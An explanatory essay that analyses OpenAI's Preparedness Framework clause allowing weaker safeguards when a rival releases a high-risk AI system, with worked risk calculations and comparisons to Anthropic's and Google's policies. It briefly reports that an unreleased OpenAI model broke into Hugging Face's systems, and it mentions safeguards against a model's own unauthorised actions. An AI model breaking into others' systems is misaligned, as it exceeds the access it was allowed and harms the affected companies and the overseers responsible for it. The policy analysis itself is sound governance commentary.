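# OpenAI's clause on relaxing safeguards when a competitor releases a high-risk AI system

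## The framework the clause belongs to

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its written policy on how staff measure dangerous capabilities in its AI models and what protections a model must have before release. The first version, labelled a beta, came out on 18 December 2023. Version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it on 15 April 2025 and added Section 4.3, which covers what OpenAI may do if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. This section ("the clause" from here on) consists of one paragraph and three conditions. Most of its terms take their meaning from the rest of the framework.

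The Preparedness Framework is voluntary. OpenAI wrote it, the company's staff apply it, and its leadership can change it. California and the European Union now have laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company meets its duties under those laws, and treats the Preparedness Framework as the company's own separate approach, which in places goes further than the law.

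### What counts as dangerous

The framework covers only *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. Most fraud, harassment and ordinary crime falls well below this threshold, and the company handles lesser harms through its other safety work.

A capability becomes a *Tracked Category*, an area OpenAI measures for each release the framework covers, if the risk from it passes five tests. The capability must have a plausible causal path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe in the sense just given. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy once it has happened.

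Version 2 has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of a system to speed up AI research, including research on itself). Each has two thresholds. A model with *High* capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. A model with *Critical* capability opens a new kind of route without ready precedent. For example, a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities if it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. The worry is that many more people could then create one.

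| Tracked Category | High capability | Critical capability |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
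| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it must have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring users, limiting access, and securing the model against theft. The requirements at the High level vary by category. Biology requires security controls, plus protection against misuse before external release. Cybersecurity requires both, plus protection against the model itself misbehaving when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. Self-improvement requires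 only security controls. The framework doesn't list the safeguards required at the Critical level, but it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, also points out this gap.

In April 2025 OpenAI stated that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to revise the framework before it got one. It announced that it would rework the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI was still using the ratings in November, when it also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in cybersecurity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

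### From evaluation to release

Before OpenAI releases a model that seems unusually good at biology, staff run automated tests on it, which the company calls scalable evaluations. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The tests for biological weapons cover the process from the first idea, through acquiring materials, to growing, formulating and releasing an agent. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, and give it the best supporting software available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They still treat the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

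The results go into a *Capabilities Report*, which staff submit to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI safety leaders. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. The group weighs the evidence as a whole, so no single score determines its conclusion.

If the SAG finds that the biology model is High, staff have to show that they can safeguard against the severe harm it could cause. They will often have started this work as soon as the model looked likely to reach the High threshold. They list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether those safeguards work. The case for the safeguards against human misuse rests on one or more of three claims. These are that the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands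 attempts to trick it, that monitoring will catch misusers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. The *Safeguards Report* sets this out, along with an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable limitations in the evidence.

The SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase OpenAI does not define numerically. The group can recommend release, ask for further testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different form of release. It sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, for a final decision. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and it can decide without the SAG's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.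 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still describes oversight by these bodies, with the committee belonging to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It also adds a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release.

The clause does not specify a separate decision-maker, so presumably the same people would apply it. OpenAI's chief executive would then have the final say, subject only to the board, on whether the conduct of one of the company's own competitors justifies weaker safeguards.

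### Baseline risk and marginal risk

The clause is headed "Marginal risk", a term OpenAI does not define. *Baseline risk* is the risk of severe harm that already exists in the world, including the risk from other developers' systems. *Marginal risk* is the risk that one more system, or one weaker safeguard, adds to that baseline.

A block of flats has two street doors, and the lock on the back door is broken, which gives the block, say, a 10 per cent chance of a burglary this year. If somebody then props open the front door, the chance rises only to 11 per cent, since most burglars would have gone round the back anyway. The baseline risk is 10 per cent and the marginal risk of the open front door is one percentage point. Had the back door locked properly, the baseline might have been 2 per cent, and propping open the front door might have raised the risk to 9 per cent, a marginal risk of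 seven points. One neighbour's carelessness with the back door therefore makes another's carelessness with the front door look less serious, even though the residents are worse off in total with the broken lock, at 11 per cent against 9. This calculation assumes that the same burglars would try both doors. If some of them only ever walk past the front, the open front door adds more than one point.

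For AI systems, the corresponding assumption is that whoever would misuse OpenAI's model could turn to the rival's model instead.

OpenAI considers other developers' systems in its ordinary release decisions as well as under the clause. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI tells it to consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments of models past the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The clause's special conditions do not apply to this judgment, so a competitor's release can affect a decision about OpenAI's own model without anyone invoking Section 4.3.

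A rival's release shouldn't change a model's rating. The High threshold in biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and the self-improvement thresholds use 2024 as their baseline. A model that gives a novice real help with a pathogen therefore stays High even if several competitors offer the same help. Their releases can only affect how much protection OpenAI requires.

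### What changed from the 2023 beta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contains no provision on competitors' releases. The closest is an instruction to the company's Preparedness team to keep the risk levels "appropriate given developments in frontier AI models" and to suggest updates if needed. A rival's release could count as such a development, but the instruction concerns where to set the thresholds between levels. It does not allow weaker safeguards for a model that has crossed a threshold. Under the beta, the Safety Advisory Group assesses proposed changes to the framework and leadership decides on them. Neither of the beta's two worked scenarios, one about a highly persuasive model and the other about a forecast of critical risk in cybersecurity, involves a competitor.

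The beta did compare models with what people could already get. A model rated "low" for weapons risk if it was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. That baseline was public information, though, not another company's AI system.

A larger difference is the test for release. The beta had four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical), and staff scored each model before and after mitigations, the beta's word for protective measures. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after mitigations was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. These limits did not depend on what anyone else was doing. In version 2 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had played no operational part. It also stopped re-running the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed, and instead assessed each safeguard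 directly. The SAG's judgement of whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk replaced the fixed limits, and that judgement can take baseline risk into account, as a fixed score could not.

Fortune (2025) drew a starker contrast, reporting that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models after appropriate precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This exaggerates the change for high-risk models. The beta's ceiling applied after mitigations, so OpenAI could already release a model with high underlying risk if the mitigations brought its score down to medium, as happens in the beta's persuasion scenario. Fortune's account is more accurate about rivals. The clause does extend to Critical capability, subject to its conditions, and the beta had no similar provision.

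OpenAI gives four reasons for the revision. First, its models had been safe to deploy in the tracked areas because of their limitations, but it expected this to end soon and would then need reliable safeguards. Second, releases had become more frequent, so tests had to keep up. Third, the company and the field had learnt from a year of working with such frameworks. Fourth, more laboratories were producing frontier models, in what OpenAI calls "a world of continual frontier AI proliferation".

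In the passage, OpenAI concludes from the growing number of developers that it should share its thinking and promote protective measures across the industry. That growth may well have motivated the clause too, but the passage does not use it to justify relaxing safeguards. Only the clause argues for that, on the grounds that a rival's poorly protected system could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

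The clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI must say publicly what it is doing and stay more protective than the other developer.

The clause can be read in three main ways. The first reading is that it is realistic about competition. Once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, strict limits on OpenAI's model heavily burden the company and its users but make the world little safer, so an honest policy should acknowledge this in advance. Critics can answer that this is how safety standards erode: the least careful developer's release leads a more careful one to loosen its rules, and those looser rules become part of the baseline for everyone else. The third reading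 is that the clause may permit very little that OpenAI couldn't already do, since the company could always rewrite a voluntary policy and the SAG already takes rivals' systems into account.

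## What the clause says and what it permits

Section 4.3 has three sentences. It opens with OpenAI recognising that another developer "might develop or release" a system with High or Critical capability, and might do so without safeguards comparable to its own. OpenAI then gives its reason, the rise in baseline risk that such a system could cause. Only the last sentence gives permission for anything. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly" how much protection it demands of its own models in "that capability area", on three conditions:

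- it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm (the risk condition);
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the change (the acknowledgment condition);
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and shares information to validate that claim (the protectiveness condition).

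### When the clause applies

A rival can meet the trigger without releasing anything, because development counts too. This makes some sense, since thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release, and OpenAI requires security controls on its own High models during development for the same reason. A rival that trained such a model on badly protected servers could therefore give OpenAI grounds to relax its safeguards before any customer had used the model.

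The rival must be "another frontier AI model developer", a term OpenAI leaves undefined. A hobbyist who removes the refusals from someone else's downloadable model probably doesn't count, although the result could be just as dangerous. The rival's system must also reach High or Critical capability, by OpenAI's own thresholds, in one of the three Tracked Categories. Persuasion is not one of them, so a rival's reckless release of a highly persuasive model would not be enough.

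"Comparable" is harder to define. The clause compares the rival's safeguards with the ones OpenAI has "committed to", which may differ from the ones it uses. For security, OpenAI lists practices it will require for any High model, including multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. Somebody could check a rival against that list. For protection against misuse, OpenAI gives only examples, which it says are not a definitive list, and commits to the result that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A rival could achieve the same result with quite different safeguards, so OpenAI would have to judge both which safeguards the rival has and how well they work.

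OpenAI must then "rigorously confirm" that all this "has occurred", so a forecast is not enough, and presumably neither is a rumour. But OpenAI sets no standard of proof and does not require anyone outside the company to agree. The framework's provisions for outside testing cover only OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI decides when a model warrants it. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

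### What OpenAI may change

The word "could" leaves the choice with OpenAI, which may confirm that a rival has released a high-risk system and still keep its own rules unchanged. "Adjust" can mean tightening or loosening the rules, but the conditions only make sense for loosening them, since OpenAI wouldn't need permission to be more careful. "Accordingly" suggests that the amount of loosening should be proportionate to what the rival did, but OpenAI doesn't explain how to work that out.

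The clause concerns the level of safeguards OpenAI requires. This requirement is a standing rule, so changing it could affect every later model in the same area, not just the next one released.

The clause lets OpenAI relax safeguards only in "that capability area", so a rival's release of a dangerous biology model would not permit OpenAI to weaken its cybersecurity safeguards. This limit restricts OpenAI more than it might seem to. Many OpenAI models will be High in both areas, and the framework requires the same security controls for each. Someone who stole such a model would get its hacking capabilities as well as its biology capabilities, so OpenAI would have to keep those controls for cybersecurity even if the clause let it relax them for biology. OpenAI could more easily relax refusals and monitoring in one area alone.

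OpenAI treats biology and chemistry as a single Tracked Category and uses its biological tests as the indicator for both. A rival's biology model could therefore allow OpenAI to weaken its chemical safeguards, if the change also met the risk condition.

The clause doesn't require the rival's model to be similar to OpenAI's, although Fortune described it as applying when a rival has released a "similar" model. A rival's High system could therefore trigger an adjustment that covers OpenAI's Critical models in the same area. The risk condition ought to prevent this, because a Critical model creates a new route to severe harm that the rival's model doesn't, but this protection depends on OpenAI's assessment of the risk.

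### The three conditions

Under the risk condition, OpenAI assesses the marginal risk of its own change and leaves out the harm the rival has already done. (Whether several such changes could add up to a large risk is a separate matter.)

OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully" here, but its capability thresholds mark the abilities that would lead to a "meaningful increase" in the risk of severe harm. If the word has the same sense in both places, the condition might permit a wide range of changes, including any with a smaller effect than the arrival of a new, unprotected High model. OpenAI may well intend something stricter, but it hasn't said so.

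The acknowledgment condition requires OpenAI only to acknowledge "that we are making the adjustment", apparently when it makes the change. OpenAI need not give advance notice, name the rival, publish its risk assessment or specify which safeguards it is weakening. Another part of the framework partly makes up for this. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying and, for models beyond the High threshold, information about their safeguards. It may redact or summarise this material to protect safety or intellectual property. A careful reader could work out some of what had changed by comparing the disclosures for two successive models.

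The protectiveness condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, which depends on the safeguards of "the other AI developer", presumably the one whose conduct triggered the clause. Strong safeguards at other companies do not raise this minimum. The word "keep" implies a continuing duty, so OpenAI would have to stay ahead if the rival improved its safeguards, but the minimum would drop if the rival abandoned them.

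Ranking two companies' safeguards can also be difficult. One company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests reliably but do little monitoring, while another might monitor closely but have a model that refuses less reliably. Which is more protective depends on who is trying to misuse the model and how. OpenAI promises to share information that validates its claim that its safeguards are more protective, but doesn't say who will receive it. It could publish the information or show it privately to a government or an outside tester. Private sharing would be reasonable for security controls, since the details could help an attacker, but the public would have to take OpenAI's word for the claim.

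### The announcement and the change log

OpenAI published a shorter account of the clause in an announcement post on the same day as the framework. In both documents, OpenAI promises to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The two documents differ on several other points.

| Point | Section 4.3 | Announcement post |
|---|---|---|
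| What the rival does | Develops or releases a system | Releases a system |
| How dangerous the system is | High or Critical in a Tracked Category | "High-risk" |
| What OpenAI confirms | That the scenario has occurred | That the risk landscape "has actually changed" |
| What OpenAI may adjust | Required safeguards in that capability area | "Our requirements" |
| Whose safeguards OpenAI must exceed | The other developer's | Not stated |
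| Sharing information to validate the claim | Promised | Not mentioned |

In the post, OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", without saying than what. Most readers will assume it means than the rival's, and the framework confirms this. The post also doesn't mention that an unreleased system can trigger the clause, or that OpenAI has committed to providing evidence that its safeguards are more protective.

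The post is stricter than the framework in one respect, because it requires OpenAI to confirm that the risk has really changed. Under Section 4.3 of the framework, it is enough that the rival's action "could" affect baseline risk, so releasing a dangerous model that hardly anyone downloads appears to meet the trigger. The framework's wording presumably prevails because the framework is the policy and the post summarizes it, though neither document settles this.

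OpenAI describes the change a third time in item 11 of the framework's change log. It says the new version makes clearer that OpenAI concentrates on marginal risk and takes into account which other systems people can already get on the market. The new version also introduces an "approach for maintaining responsible safeguards and reinforcing responsible practices across the industry", for use if "another actor releases a system we would assess as having High or Critical capability".

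Item 11 describes the clause rather flatteringly. A reader would expect a provision about keeping safeguards up, and would not guess that Section 4.3 allows OpenAI to lower them. Item 11 does make clear, however, that OpenAI's own assessment of the rival's system is decisive. Its reference to other systems on the market is also broad enough to cover the ordinary release process, where OpenAI considers rivals' models without using the clause.

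### Who decides, and what OpenAI leaves open

Appendix B of the framework, which sets out who makes decisions, contains no separate procedure for Section 4.3. OpenAI could treat an adjustment as part of a deployment decision or as a change to the framework. In both cases the SAG recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision, with no outsider voting at any stage. OpenAI allows a fast track when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, and a rival's sudden release might qualify. Employees can request a summary of the SAG's recommendations and report suspected breaches of the policy.

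OpenAI's more recent wording is, if anything, looser. In November 2026 it wrote that its determinations about whether protections are adequate "may be reviewed" with the SAG.

OpenAI does not limit how long an adjustment may last. It promises to review the whole framework at least once a year, but the clause does not require it to restore the old safeguards when circumstances change. If the competitor withdrew its system, the reason for the adjustment would be gone, but the adjustment could remain in place until OpenAI ended it.

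The clause also sets no absolute minimum, a level of protection below which OpenAI will not go whatever its competitors do. The rest of the framework does not clearly set one either. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, meaning how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The nearest thing to a minimum is the general rule that safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk before OpenAI deploys a High model. OpenAI doesn't explain how the clause fits with this rule, and the heading "Marginal risk" doesn't settle the question. The rule may still apply in full, with the clause only letting OpenAI change how it meets the rule. Or the clause may be an exception that lets OpenAI release a model whose safeguards would otherwise fall short.

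OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It is harder to tell whether the clause lets OpenAI lift this halt because a rival has continued developing a Critical system. The framework lists the halt under "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the clause expressly covers rivals who develop Critical systems, which suggests that OpenAI could lift it. But OpenAI elsewhere explains "additional safeguards" for Critical models as "safety and security controls", and the halt applies when OpenAI has not yet specified those controls, which suggests that the clause does not cover the halt. The second reading seems more natural, but the wording permits both.

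OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that it may not need the clause to get past the halt. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls and let other work continue. It had not yet given the model a final rating, so it could argue that the halt did not yet apply. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical in a post that also described the safeguards it required for such a model, against both human misuse and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It had restarted a large training run four days earlier.

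If the halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards, OpenAI can end it by specifying them, and no rival has to do anything. But once such safeguards exist, they are plainly something whose required level the clause could lower. The rules for this stage are also still changing. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company argued that structured safety documentation should be a requirement before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and added that it was working on a framework to codify the practice. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.)

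### How a rival's release can count without the clause

The SAG's ordinary duty to weigh the "baseline risk from other deployments" comes from Section 4.2, directly before the clause.

This route is much less demanding than the clause. Under Section 4.2 the SAG considers "any public evidence" of how other companies protect their models, which could be just a company's own safety report, and it doesn't have to rigorously confirm anything. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that a rival's model influenced the judgment, although its general promise to publish its reasoning should apply if that influence was decisive. OpenAI also doesn't have to stay more protective than the rival. The SAG must still conclude that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, but it takes the rival's model into account when doing so.

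Section 4.2 is narrower in one way, since it refers only to deployments. It doesn't cover a system that a rival has built but keeps in-house, unless the rival's own use of the system counts as a deployment. OpenAI also leaves open whether a high baseline should count for or against weaker safeguards. A high baseline might make them look acceptable, because people who want to misuse a model have other options. It could also be a reason for more caution, for instance if a criminal could combine two companies' models to do what neither would help with alone.

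Section 4.2 seems to govern whether one model's safeguards are good enough, while Section 4.3 seems to govern changes to what OpenAI requires across a whole area. The distinction is fairly clear for security, where the framework lists required practices, so OpenAI should need Section 4.3 to drop one of them because of a rival. The framework has no fixed list for protection against misuse, so OpenAI could approve lighter safeguards for one model after another under Section 4.2 without ever formally adjusting a requirement.

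A rival's release doesn't affect a model's biology rating in the same way, because OpenAI measures the High threshold there against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The "net new" test for Tracked Categories similarly uses what people could do "without access to frontier AI" as its baseline, so OpenAI can't stop tracking biology on the grounds that every competitor's model can now do the same thing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators in May 2026, keeps the 2021 comparison for biological and chemical threats.

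The cybersecurity threshold has no date attached. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". If competitors' models had already removed a bottleneck, someone at OpenAI could argue that the company's own model did not remove it. That argument would be strained and would fit badly with the rest of the framework, but the cybersecurity wording does not exclude it as clearly as the 2021 date does in biology.

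### A worked case

Suppose a rival releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with High biological capability and no effective safeguards. Suppose also that OpenAI is about to release its own model with High biological capability, available only through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI trains this model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors its users, and checks the identity of anyone who wants help with advanced laboratory work. It would like to drop the identity checks, which annoy legitimate scientists.

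OpenAI first assesses what the rival's model can do. Because OpenAI can download the model, it can run its own biological tests, covering the stages from first idea to release of a biological agent. It can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, as a determined attacker would. Suppose the results show that the model has High capability by OpenAI's standard.

OpenAI would next have to check the rival's safeguards. Its framework recognises three ways of showing that a model is safe from misuse, and none of them works for an open-weight model. Users can train the refusals away. The rival can't monitor what people do with the model on their own computers. It also can't restrict access to trustworthy people, because anyone can download the file. A developer can sometimes keep dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model by filtering its training data, but a model that still tests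 as High evidently has the knowledge. This case is about as easy to confirm as any, since with a closed model OpenAI would have to rely much more on what the rival disclosed.

OpenAI now has two ways to drop identity checks. The SAG must consider the rival's model anyway when it reviews OpenAI's release, and under Section 4.2 it could conclude that refusals and monitoring are sufficient without those checks. OpenAI would then make no special announcement. If OpenAI wants to remove the identity-check requirement for all its High biology models, it should use the clause and meet the conditions.

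The risk condition requires an estimate of how much harm the change would add. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a determined novice with 2021 tools succeeds in making a biological weapon in 1 out of 1,000 attempts. With the rival's model, the novice succeeds in 10, and with OpenAI's model, once the identity checks are removed, in 12. OpenAI's model adds 11 successes per 1,000 attempts compared with 2021, so it is still High. Compared with the world after the rival's release, removing the checks adds only 2.

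The smaller figure assumes that every novice can already use the rival's model. Suppose instead that half lack the equipment or skill to run it, and that OpenAI's identity checks had kept all novices from getting dangerous help from its own model. Before the change, half the novices succeed 10 times per 1,000 attempts and the other half succeed once, for an average of 5.5. Afterwards, they can all use OpenAI's model and succeed 12 times per 1,000. The change now adds 6.5 successes per 1,000 attempts, more than three times the smaller figure, although both models are the same as in the first estimate. OpenAI would have to decide which estimate is more accurate and whether the increase is "meaningful", and its framework gives no number for either judgment.

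If the SAG decides that the added risk is small enough and recommends the change, and the chief executive approves it, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. A single sentence announcing that it has changed its safeguard requirements for biology would probably meet this requirement. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to name the rival's model, describe the tests, or explain why it thinks the added risk is small.

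The protectiveness condition is easy to meet here because the rival has no effective safeguards. OpenAI would be more protective if its refusals stopped some misusers or its monitoring caught a few of them. To validate the claim, it could share how often expert testers got past its refusals and how quickly it fixed the weaknesses they found. It could also remove much more than the identity checks and still be more protective than the rival. The trigger is easiest to confirm in this case, but the limit on how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards depends almost entirely on how honestly and carefully it assesses the added risk.

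A year later, the rival might release a new version with good safeguards. People who downloaded the old version would still have it, so the baseline risk would not return to its earlier level. OpenAI's relaxed requirement would also remain, because the clause has no expiry date. It could then apply to a later biology model much stronger than the one OpenAI assessed. If that later model were Critical, it could help an expert create a new kind of threat, which the rival's old model could not do. OpenAI would need a new risk assessment before it could rely on the rival's original release again.

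## The case for the clause as realism about competition

OpenAI gives its reason for the clause in one sentence of Section 4.3, and few people outside the company seem to have defended the clause by name. The day after publication, Fortune presented the clause as a target of criticism, citing Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. The case for the clause comes mainly from what developers report about the burden of safeguards and from similar provisions that Anthropic and Google wrote.

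### OpenAI's own reasoning

OpenAI says that a rival's release would raise the baseline risk and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. The second effect matters more to the argument. It could justify relaxing a safeguard because the safeguard prevents less harm when some of the people it stops can get the same help from the rival's model. A higher baseline risk alone would give OpenAI no reason to relax, and might give it a reason to do more.

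OpenAI doesn't put this in numbers, but the reasoning has a simple form. Let H be the expected harm that a safeguard would prevent in a year if no other dangerous model existed. Let s be the share of that harm that would now happen anyway through the rival's model, and C the yearly cost of the safeguard to OpenAI and its users. The safeguard is worth its cost as long as

(1 − s) × H > C

The rival's release raises s without changing H or C. A safeguard that was worth having before the release is no longer worth it if s now exceeds 1 − C/H.

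Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $2 billion of expected harm a year, twenty times its cost. Dropping it would make sense only if the rival's model made more than 95 per cent of that harm unavoidable. At 90 per cent, the safeguard would still prevent $200 million of harm for $100 million. A safeguard that initially prevented harm worth only twice its cost would stop being worthwhile at 50 per cent.

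The reasoning is therefore strongest for burdensome safeguards that were already barely worth having, and weak for those that prevent a lot of harm with little burden. The clause doesn't make this distinction, since it doesn't require OpenAI to show that the safeguard it wants to weaken is very burdensome.

### What safeguards cost

The most obvious drawback of safeguards is that they can make models refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI wants its most capable cybersecurity models to help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*. But a defender looking for a flaw in her own company's software asks many of the same questions as an attacker, so a model that refuses attackers will often refuse defenders too. Biologists have the same problem. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI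 expected some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from science, engineering and research, including from the capabilities it tracks as dangerous.

Monitoring and security take computing power, staff and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. (An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.) Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff had to bring their training runs up to the new requirements before continuing, however long that took. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in the May 2025 version of its own policy that its ASL-3 security standard would occupy roughly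 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. The standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model, though not the most sophisticated state programmes.

These figures probably overstate what OpenAI would save by relaxing a safeguard. Safeguards are expensive to build, but OpenAI expects to reuse them, so most releases should need few new ones. Relaxing them later saves only the running costs. The costs may also be bearable. Anthropic reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post on the policy's latest rewrite, that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost to its operations.

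OpenAI's framework also already allows it to give vetted people a model that refuses less, so it can help defenders without waiting for a rival to act. This still leaves the burden of vetting and costs such as the computing bill.

### Promises a company can keep

Suppose a company promises never to sell a biology model without a certain safeguard, whatever its competitors do. Two years later, three competitors are selling the same capability without the safeguard, and the company is losing customers. Supporters of the clause would doubt that the company would keep its promise, and outsiders who shared that doubt would have given the promise less weight from the start. If the company states an exception in advance, people know when the rule doesn't apply and have more reason to believe the company will follow it otherwise.

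Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has allowed for exceptions of this kind since its first version, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help in the defence. It would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

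That passage concerned a situation close to war. In version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote that could apply to an ordinary competitor. Under it, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little risk. The footnote is six months older than OpenAI's clause and uses the same reasoning about marginal risk.

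Anthropic committed to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk if it lowered its safeguards. OpenAI's clause includes no such duty. The duty follows from the reasoning for relaxing, since a company that relaxes because it can't solve a problem alone ought to take the problem to somebody who can. OpenAI promises elsewhere in its framework to contribute to better policies on pandemic preparedness and cyberdefence, but the clause doesn't require it to do more of this when it relaxes.

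Until February 2026, Anthropic also had to restrict deployment and the training of more capable models if it could not show that its safeguards met the required standard. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause. In a clarification that April, Anthropic (2026) noted that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it.

In the post on version 3.0, Anthropic explained that one company alone might find it impossible to put some of the later safeguards in place. Its example was the highest security standard proposed by RAND, an American research institute, for protecting models against the most capable states. RAND itself considered meeting this standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.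 It chose commitments it considered difficult but achievable.

Supporters of OpenAI's clause can take this as confirmation that companies break strict promises when they become burdensome. But Anthropic's policy already had a stated exception for a rival's conduct, and Anthropic rewrote the policy anyway. It gave three reasons: tests could not clearly show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the higher requirements were very hard to meet alone. None of these involves a particular rival's confirmed release of an unprotected model, so an exception like OpenAI's may leave out much of the pressure that makes companies abandon their promises.

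Anthropic credits its strict promise, while it lasted, with pushing the company to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse. OpenAI's requirements can have the same effect as long as nobody triggers the clause. In this respect the clause compares well with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, because it at least keeps OpenAI's full requirements as the default. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from the more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry.

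### Conditions stated in advance

OpenAI can always change a voluntary policy, but in this clause it set out what it would have to establish before relaxing any safeguards. A company that waits to set such conditions until it is losing customers can choose its reasons to fit the result it wants. Written conditions also give employees something to cite if, for example, OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the clause without acknowledging it.

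Google addressed the same problem ten weeks before OpenAI's clause, and attached no conditions to its warning. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 4 February 2025, Google said that it might make its own use of the protocols conditional on other developers adopting similar ones. Like OpenAI, it argued that some protections lose much of their value to society if only one developer applies them.

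In the same document, Google said it might also adjust its recommended security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's reason for relaxing safeguards, which is that a rival's model has made the world more dangerous.

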